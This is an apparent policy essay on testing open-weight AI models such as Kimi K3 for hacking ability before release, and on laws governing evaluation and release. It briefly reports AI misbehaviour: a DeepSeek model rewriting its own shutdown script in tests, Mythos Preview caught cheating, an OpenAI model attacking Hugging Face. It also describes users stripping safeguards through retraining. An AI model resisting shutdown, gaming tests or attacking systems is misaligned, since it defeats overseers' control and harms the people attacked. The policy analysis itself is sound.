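Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company called it the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have added filters or withdrawn the model. CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability in that time and published their results four days before the weights came out.

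CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, averaged 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts.

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

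The test measured Kimi K3's abilities well. It showed that Kimi K3 was far behind the best models but could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. However, neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The EU's AI Office can request that a provider recall a model, but a recall would not delete the copies people have already downloaded, so no test result after that date could lead to a full withdrawal.

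Not all weakening of safeguards is deliberate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can damage a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The results of testing the original model's refusals may therefore not apply to modified copies. Evaluating the original's capabilities still gives a useful minimum, because a modified copy can usually do at least as much as the original.

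Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes,

which would fill the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal would have to buy or rent those, which costs money and may leave a trail. This obstacle does not last long for any given level of ability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of a year earlier or less, according to its research page, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

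Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, which users cannot undo just by switching off a filter. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The precaution removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, and someone with the weights could try to restore the lost ability by training the model on hacking material.

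On 8 December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). With so few attempts, the difference means nothing. Neither model got through AISI's hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. AISI did not need a jailbreak, because K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42. Red-teaming Mythos's safeguards does not stop anyone from using K3.1 Pro for such an attack.

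### Stolen weights and developers abroad

A closed model would be in the same position if someone stole its weights, and a good red-team result would then provide little assurance. A capability evaluation would still show how much damage the theft could do, and so how well the company needs to protect the weights.

Abilities may also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 2026). When distillation works, the new developer can copy the abilities without the safeguards.

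Governments can also do little to make a foreign company test before it publishes. China screens models before release, but mainly for political and other unlawful content. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided whether to restrict open weights, though observers have long predicted that it would. In the July 2026 speech that many people took as an endorsement of open models, Xi Jinping also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

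### How far open models trail closed ones

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers take the best open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that reached it. The lag is the time between the two releases.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
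| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures in AISI's range for July 2026 come from different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about 4 months behind on short hacking tasks and almost 7 months behind on long attacks. AISI relies less on the result for long attacks because it had fewer of them. K3.1 Pro fits the range, since Moonshot planned to publish its weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The estimates do not show a steady trend, and nobody has measured the lag for biological weapons in this way.

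These figures could overstate or understate closed models' lead. *How far behind are open models?* explains that closed models look further ahead than they are because the first model to reach a given score has often had some luck, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, so the practical gap may be wider than the benchmarks suggest.

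The lag is also measured from past releases, so it doesn't show how long the next closed model will stay ahead. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but the next gap could be shorter or longer. In July AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the leap in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

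The lag between closed and open models gives defenders advance warning. If testers find that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, defenders should expect an open model to be able to do it within about half a year. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that at some point in 2027 open models will match the best closed models of late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended red-teaming for this kind of early warning because they thought any model could be misused.

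Half a year is enough to repair a browser but may be too short to replace a hospital's old equipment. Even a prompt repair can help attackers until it reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Testing closed models can therefore give defenders time to prepare, but it does not prevent criminals from eventually getting the same abilities. That time is more useful if defenders also get early use of the tested model, as selected organisations did with Mythos Preview. Holding back a closed model after a bad result keeps it from criminals for now, but it gives defenders more notice only if open developers depend on that model to catch up. If they make progress on their own, they will reach the same abilities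 at about the same time whether or not the closed model is released.

### Four replies to the problem

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any AI model, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. The government could withdraw a model later if further testing found a flaw. The article argues that China could hardly object, since it already screens foreign models, and that the early tests of Kimi K3 show such reviews are feasible. Moonshot would have a commercial reason to cooperate, because many American companies use Chinese models.

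The proposal's weakness is that criminals can get models outside the lawful market. If Moonshot failed the test and published the weights anyway, American cloud companies would have to stop offering the model, but a criminal could still download it from a server abroad. The proposal would work best on developers that want American customers enough to hold back a dangerous model everywhere.

A rival article in Just Security favours tighter restrictions on Chinese models. It cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference matters for people who use the hosted versions, but much less for a criminal who has the weights of either country's open models and can remove the refusals.

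Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer decides how openly to publish each model according to its assessed risk. They would allow open weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They doubt that licence terms do much to prevent misuse, noting that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence banned it. They also recognise that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous, so the scheme needs common standards.

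DeepSeek adopted a version of this on 3 December 2026. Under its policy, approval for the hosted service no longer covers publication of the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The company compares each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

- **L1:** A model weaker than the best open one can go out under standard procedures.
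- **L2:** A model that at least matches the best open one but not the leading closed ones needs further tests, measures to reduce the risk and approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3:** A model that matches the leading closed ones in any area can have open weights only if DeepSeek documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

The comparison with existing open models follows the logic of marginal risk, but it means that a careless release by any company raises the level of danger DeepSeek treats as routine. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Z.ai has also shown some restraint. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work.

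A third reply is to test the model in the form misusers will have. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will repeat its tests without the filters that protect the hosted service. In tests by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% with them. That experiment concerned loss of control, but filters could hide a model's potential for misuse in the same way.

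Removing outside filters is only the easiest modification. In a stricter test, testers would also retrain the model to stop refusing, add specialist data and connect it to good hacking tools, on a budget like that of a capable criminal group. This is probably the most useful test for an open-weight model, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. The results would be less reliable in later years, because any published weights will still be in circulation and people may have better methods.

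The last reply is that openness makes society safer overall. Jeremy Howard was early to make this case, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published on the website of his research group, fast.ai. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of development. He predicted that strict licensing would give a few companies enormous power and tempt others to steal the weights. With open models, he argued, far more experts could look for threats and build defences.

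The strongest evidence for this view since then is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against a real attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from criminals once others have published them.

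Stoica's point is hard to rebut for abilities that are already freely available, where the benefits to defenders and researchers favour openness. It is much weaker for an ability that no open model has yet, because nobody can reverse its first release. The case for openness also depends on the type of misuse and can change quickly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but substantial risk for intimate deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people). Their judgement about software flaws would be hard to extend to the hacking abilities of late 2026.

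### What a test can reveal about four types of misuse

The table assumes competent testers with full access to the model before release.

| Misuse | What a test can reveal | What it will probably miss | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | How persuasive the model's messages are, and whether it refuses openly criminal requests | Ordinary letters, translations and web pages that a fraudster uses to deceive people | Users can remove refusals, though many frauds never trigger them |
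| Intimate deepfakes | Whether the model can make such images, and how easily users get around a block on nudity | Whether the person shown consented, if the developer allows some nudity | Users can retrain the model to remove the block |
| Cyberattack | Which flaws the model can exploit, how far it gets in a simulated network, and how long the filters hold | Whether the user has permission to attack the system, and how the model would do against alert defenders | The ability remains, while filters and account checks do not |
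| Biological weapons | What the model knows, how good its plans are, and whether it withholds the most dangerous content | Whether general biology questions serve a weapon, and whether the user could do the laboratory work | The knowledge remains, and users can remove refusals |

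## Should release depend on passing tests, and who should run them?

A test prevents misuse only if someone acts on the result. Today the developer usually makes that decision, and it loses money by holding a model back. Governments have four main options, from most lenient to strictest: invite companies to share their models, require them to publish how they test, require them to admit independent evaluators, or forbid the release of a model that fails. California and New York have chosen publication, and Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. The EU requires more testing but no official approval before release.

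The evidence so far favours compulsory outside evaluation of the largest developers. A general power to block releases is harder to defend, because test results are often inconclusive. There is a good case for blocking releases that risk a few very severe harms, especially when a company is about to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California came close to adopting a release condition in 2024. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

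The words "materially enable" made the rule cover misuse as well as accidents, since a model could fail because of how a criminal would use it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

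Under SB 1047, developers would have first judged for themselves whether the risk was reasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that judged badly. This is milder than requiring a licence, but it would have left a careful company unsure what a court would later call unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Jared Kaplan's figures on the Claude models of 2026 support him. But a legislature could answer this objection by choosing a better threshold. The same objection applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which uses the same threshold plus a revenue test.

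The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar rule, requiring developers to hold back unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December follows SB 53, which has no such requirement. CSIS likewise finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly turn existing industry practice into a legal duty.

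### The British case for voluntary access

The UK has the best-known government testers in the world, but no law requires anyone to give them access. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for such a law. Constantin (2026) reports his reasons in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He told the BBC that if Britain made independent testing a legal duty, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also thinks no single country could pass such a law, because the race is largely between the United States and China. The Guardian reported that officials also worry the AI Security Institute (AISI) might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

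That last worry is the strongest argument for a voluntary system. AISI has found jailbreaks before launch and reported them in time for developers to fix them. A company that sees testers as free expert help may show them an unfinished model and explain its weaknesses. If the same testers could start a prosecution, the company would have reason to route every question through its lawyers and disclose only what the law required.

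But a voluntary system depends on developers' goodwill, and most of the companies that promised access at Bletchley Park were slow to give it. A developer can also withdraw access once the results start to damage its interests, and AISI has little recourse when it cannot verify a fix, as with GPT-5.5.

Reynolds's fear of losing access is more plausible for Britain than for a larger market. Most of the leading American developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests they will accept legal duties in order to keep selling in Europe. Britain has far fewer customers. But South Korea, whose economy is smaller than Britain's, already makes developers assess risks, although not through independent tests. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

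One day earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had taken the opposite view to Reynolds. In a speech at the Doha Forum, she called for an established requirement that developers give independent researchers access to their models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government wants to pursue something similar through an international agreement on AI safety, the proposed "Manchester Compact", during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before those talks finish.

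### Is publication enough?

A duty to publish gives outsiders something to check. The American Enterprise Institute would start with this duty because it does not commit the state to any particular test. The state only has to hold companies to what they have said they will do, without deciding which virology exam best predicts danger, which testers themselves disagree about.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a similar starting point but ask for more in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose that the state trust companies to design their own risk management, since the companies have most of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public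 bodies would then verify the companies' claims, and what the government learns could support stricter rules later.

California's SB 53 requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to an official California Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that nobody systematically checks these explanations. It predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

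ARI's criticism is hard to answer. A false statement about testing looks just like a true one until someone inspects the records, and the public usually cannot. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. They value publication because it prepares for verification. A state that stopped at publication would be trusting statements about testing without checking them.

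### How outside evaluation kept disappearing

Legislators have written compulsory outside evaluation into several bills and then removed it. CSIS traces the clause through each of them:

- **New York:** The first version of the RAISE Act required it. After fierce opposition, it was missing from the text that Hochul signed.
- **California:** SB 53 did not require it at first. Legislators added it in July 2025 and took it out again before the bill reached Newsom.
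- **Illinois:** SB 315 kept it. The state senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.
- **Michigan:** H.B. 4668 contains it too, but in June 2026 the bill was still far from final approval.

The EU reached a compromise. The AI Act requires an evaluation but lets the provider do it internally. The Code of Practice adds outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough or the provider cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that the Code went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's work on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

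Bengio's point holds even if developers are honest. A developer chooses which version to test, how hard to probe it, when to stop, and which tests to repeat when results are unclear. Each choice can be defensible and still be biased towards release, particularly when a competitor has just launched something better. Anthropic has chosen to hold models back, but a rule has to work for companies that would choose differently.

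The best argument for leaving testing to the developer is that its engineers know how to get the most out of the model and have better software for doing so than outsiders do. An evaluator who has only three weeks may miss an ability that the company's own team would have found, and then publish a reassuring report. So outside evaluation works best as a check on the company's tests. The evaluator can repeat some of them, try attacks the company left out, and read the records of individual runs. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating by reading such records.

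The audit requirement that Illinois kept is narrow. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, that the audit takes place once a year and mainly checks whether a company follows its own guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. A company with a weak safety framework could therefore follow it fully and pass.

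### The Massachusetts provision

Massachusetts may go further. Its senate has passed a bill that would require independent evaluators to examine the models themselves. The details are in an amendment of 23 July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which separates auditing from evaluation. An auditor would check once a year whether a large developer has complied with the law. An evaluator would assess at least once every 120 days how dangerous the developer's models are in each category of catastrophic risk, based on what they can do, how someone might use them to cause harm, and how good the safeguards are.

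The evaluator also reviews the company's own risk report and states where it disagrees, including on whether the company redacted more than necessary. The company must provide unredacted documents, answer relevant questions reasonably and give the evaluator access to its most capable frontier models, but it may restrict note-taking and copying or require the work to be done on its premises. The evaluator publishes its report within 30 days of delivering it, redacting only what the law allows.

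The state could not use the findings to halt development, but a hospital could read them when choosing a supplier, as could an insurer when setting a premium. A company that had ignored a public warning would also find it harder to defend itself in court after a disaster. Without a pass mark, there is less danger of false assurance, because testers can explain in a reasoned report that the biology result is solid and the hacking result is not, a difference that a certificate would hide.

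Anthropic has called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI opposes it and would prefer states to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers fear.

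The amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, which weakens the objection about delay. A developer could launch a model the day after one evaluation and not face the next for almost four months. The reviews might slow a launch indirectly by taking up staff time, but the more serious problem is that people might have been using a model, or downloading its weights, for months by the time an evaluator reported on it.

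OpenAI's point about inconsistency is stronger. If ten states each required a separate evaluation on their own timetable, a company would spend more on compliance but wouldn't learn ten times as much. States could avoid this by accepting each other's evaluations.

The provision may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of a large economic development bill. The state's House of Representatives passed a version without any frontier AI rules by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still deadlocked on 3 December. The bill lapses unless they agree on a final text and the chambers pass it by 5 January 2027, when the session ends. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in her own proposal, would also have to accept them.

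### Should a government be able to block a release?

Publication and outside evaluation leave the final decision on release with the company. They influence developers that care about their reputation, their customers or the courts, but have the least effect on developers that care little about these. A power to block release is the only one of the four options that binds such developers. It would also help careful developers, which now lose business to rivals when they delay a release.

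In her Doha speech, Metreweli compared AI testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, which companies cannot sell without approval. The comparison supports independent testing, but it supports blocking a model's release less well. Drug trials measure an agreed outcome, such as how many patients recover, and patients later take the same pill that researchers tested. AI testers have no agreed measure of how much help to a weapon-maker is too much, and a model can become more capable after release when someone connects it to better tools. A regulator of misuse also has to predict what hostile people will do, while a drug regulator mostly considers what happens to patients who take the medicine as directed.

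Some wrong decisions are therefore certain, and it is possible to work out roughly when they are worth accepting. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models a year, one of which would enable a catastrophe. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fail 10% of the harmless ones. In an average year it would block

1 × 0.8 = 0.8 dangerous models and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 harmless ones.

About 17.3 models would pass, and 0.2 of those would be dangerous, or roughly 1 in 87, compared with 1 in 20 before the tests. Passing is real evidence of safety, but a company that advertised its model as "government-approved" would give the false sense of security that Newsom warned about.

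Let H be the harm that blocking a dangerous model prevents and D the cost of needlessly blocking a harmless one. The power is worth having if

0.8 × H > 1.9 × D, so H > 2.4 × D.

If a needless block cost $500 million in delayed benefits, the power to block releases would be worth having once the harm it prevented exceeded about $1.2 billion. American laws already define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths and serious injuries, so the figure is not absurdly high. But if only one model in 200 were dangerous, the break-even point would rise about tenfold, to $12 billion. The power should therefore cover only the gravest harms and the few models with a realistic chance of being dangerous, because if it applied to every new model, it would mostly stop harmless products.

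H is also smaller than the total damage criminals could do with the model, because an open-weight model with the same ability may appear within months. Blocking prevents more harm when the model under review is itself the open-weight model that would make a new ability widely available. Releasing that model by mistake is permanent, while a mistaken delay lasts some months.

Opponents also fear that an administration could use this power to hold up a company it disliked, or to clear one that had donated to its campaign. This objection is less decisive because officials can evidently stop a model already, as they did when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A statute could let officials block a release only over harms it names, require them to give reasons, set a deadline after which the release goes ahead, and let the company appeal to a court.

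Such a deadline would also limit delay. If evaluators worked alongside the company's own team in the last month before a launch, a harmless model might not be delayed. The worst cases would be those with unclear results, and the law would have to state whether the company or the government prevails in them. It is reasonable to make the company prove safety before it publishes the weights of a model that has shown a new and very dangerous ability. For a hosted model, which the company can restrict again within hours, it makes more sense to put the burden of proof on the government.

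### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most developed federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would impose greater duties on larger developers, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and verification, and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

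The bill deals with the problem of rules going out of date by leaving much of the detail to the organisations that do the checking. Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects endorsements of the bill. In it, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and freeze them in place, and that competing verifiers can keep up better. But verifiers might compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high grades to the bonds of banks that paid them. Competition helps only if verifiers lose something when they miss a danger, and Freedman does want them to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

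Several supporters have reservations about how the bill treats the states. It would override state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. No clause ties this override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would remain overridden and nothing would replace them. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, wants the state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. ARI considers the bill an improvement on the prior proposal but says it needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

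Senators are negotiating a stricter bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Developers would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts. Cruz has described the aim as preventing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is close to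 the narrow scope that the calculation above supports.

Other proposals by the end of the year included the outline of a SAFE AI Act, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and Trahan's November revisions to her own bill.

| Proposal | Who would check the model | Could the government stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent auditors and verifiers | Supporters mention emergency powers | Before House committees since 23 July 2026 |
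| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Still in dispute | Yes, subject to a court challenge | No text by mid-September 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Independent evaluators, at least every 120 days | No | In negotiation; lapses unless passed by 5 January 2027 |
| UK government policy | AISI, by agreement with developers | No | Ministers reject a legal duty and seek an international agreement |

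Congress has moved slowly despite some pressure. After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in the summer, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). On 16 September, ten members from both parties sent a letter urging House leaders to act on these "warning shots" before a catastrophe (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). By the next day, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

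### What the companies want

OpenAI has asked for regulation more than once. In 2023 it supported licences for powerful models. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The blueprint would also make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models.

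On 9 September OpenAI went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the requests, including common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also asked for "alignment-evaluation gates", which would require a model to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before anyone deploys it. That is a release condition, but it concerns loss of control more than misuse, since an obedient model could still help a criminal build a weapon.

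The company also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI therefore does not oppose all outside evaluation. Its disagreement with Massachusetts is over how often evaluations happen, how thorough they are, and whether each state sets its own terms.

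Stanciuc is wary because companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. Large developers can afford auditors that a new competitor cannot, and they would benefit from one mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. CNHI reports that Illinois legislators pursued a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, often begins this way.

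The large companies don't all agree, however. Google and OpenAI are on the other side from Anthropic over a Massachusetts AI safety bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic has its own interests in the matter, since it already plans to embed outside evaluators and would have to change less than its rivals. A legislature can use this disagreement, because if one large developer accepts frequent evaluations, the others will find it harder to argue that the requirement is impossible.

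### Are there enough evaluators?

All the stricter options require people who can do the testing. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and the EU's AI Office has an evaluation unit of 36 people. AISI has about £80 million a year. Metreweli compared that with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is £25,000 for every £1 AISI has.

The number of people a law would require is smaller than this contrast suggests. Suppose six companies counted as large developers under the Massachusetts provision. Each would need about three evaluations a year. If each evaluation covered four kinds of risk, and each kind occupied five people for 20 business days, the work would come to

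6 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 7,200 working days a year.

At 220 working days per person, that is about 33 full-time testers, nearly as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. If each cost $400,000 a year with overheads, the total would be about $13 million, or $2.2 million per company. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, but 22% for a start-up with $10 million, which is why a revenue threshold makes sense for routine evaluations. However, a small company can also build a dangerous model, which the threshold would miss. Giving a cheap capability test to everyone above a modest size, and a full evaluation only to models that score highly, would catch some of these without making the other small companies pay for full evaluations.

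These invented figures leave out laboratory trials, computing time and secure premises. They also assume that the 33 people can be found. Evaluating biological risk well requires an understanding of both virology and language models, and developers compete to hire people who have it. The contributors to *Trust but Verify* give an idea of how small the field is. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

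A shortage of evaluators can also weaken the law by making it easier for a provider to use the EU Code's exception for those that cannot find an evaluator. To increase the supply, the Massachusetts amendment instructs the attorney general to set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides the money, and support new organisations. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because he expects federal third-party evaluation to build capacity quickly. If lawmakers waited until there were enough evaluators before requiring evaluation, they might wait indefinitely, because few people will start such an organisation before anyone has to hire it.

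Access is another obstacle. An evaluator who can only send requests to the finished product, like an ordinary customer, cannot tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. One who sees internal evidence may be unable to publish it, as METR found at Anthropic. The Massachusetts evaluators would be able to publicly challenge redactions of such evidence, whereas METR could do so only as far as Anthropic had agreed.

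The amendment bars an evaluator from depending financially on the developer, but lets the developer pay it at market rates if there is no other source of money. The payment cannot depend on the findings, and the evaluator has to disclose its funding and other recent work for the company to the attorney general. These rules prevent a crude bribe, but a developer can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, and an evaluator with few clients has reason to worry about losing one. The amendment also lets the attorney general rate evaluators on their thoroughness and their record of identifying risks, which would give them a reason to be strict. A more reliable solution would be for the state to collect a fee from each developer and choose the evaluator itself.

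Government testers do not depend on developers for their income, and they can use classified knowledge that no private firm should have. But they face political pressure and, in Britain, the fear of losing access to models. It would be sensible for them to run the tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on weapons and flaws in government networks, and for private evaluators to do the more routine work and publish their reports.

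## Which other rules act against misuse?

Besides testing a model and deciding whether to release it, governments and companies can check who uses it, watch for suspicious patterns, screen orders for dangerous materials, repair the systems that criminals attack, and punish people or companies after misuse occurs. Some of these measures work even against a criminal with an open-weight model. Repair was the slowest of them in 2026, because AI found software flaws far faster than people could fix them.

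### From capability to harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse Chain". Someone gains the means to do harm, uses them and causes the harm, and then other people respond. They see three points at which to intervene:

- **Capabilities:** A developer can limit what a model does or who may use it. A government can also restrict other things the misuser needs, such as chemicals.
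- **Harm:** Once the misuse is under way, others can limit the damage, for example with a mail filter that catches a fraudulent message before anyone reads it.
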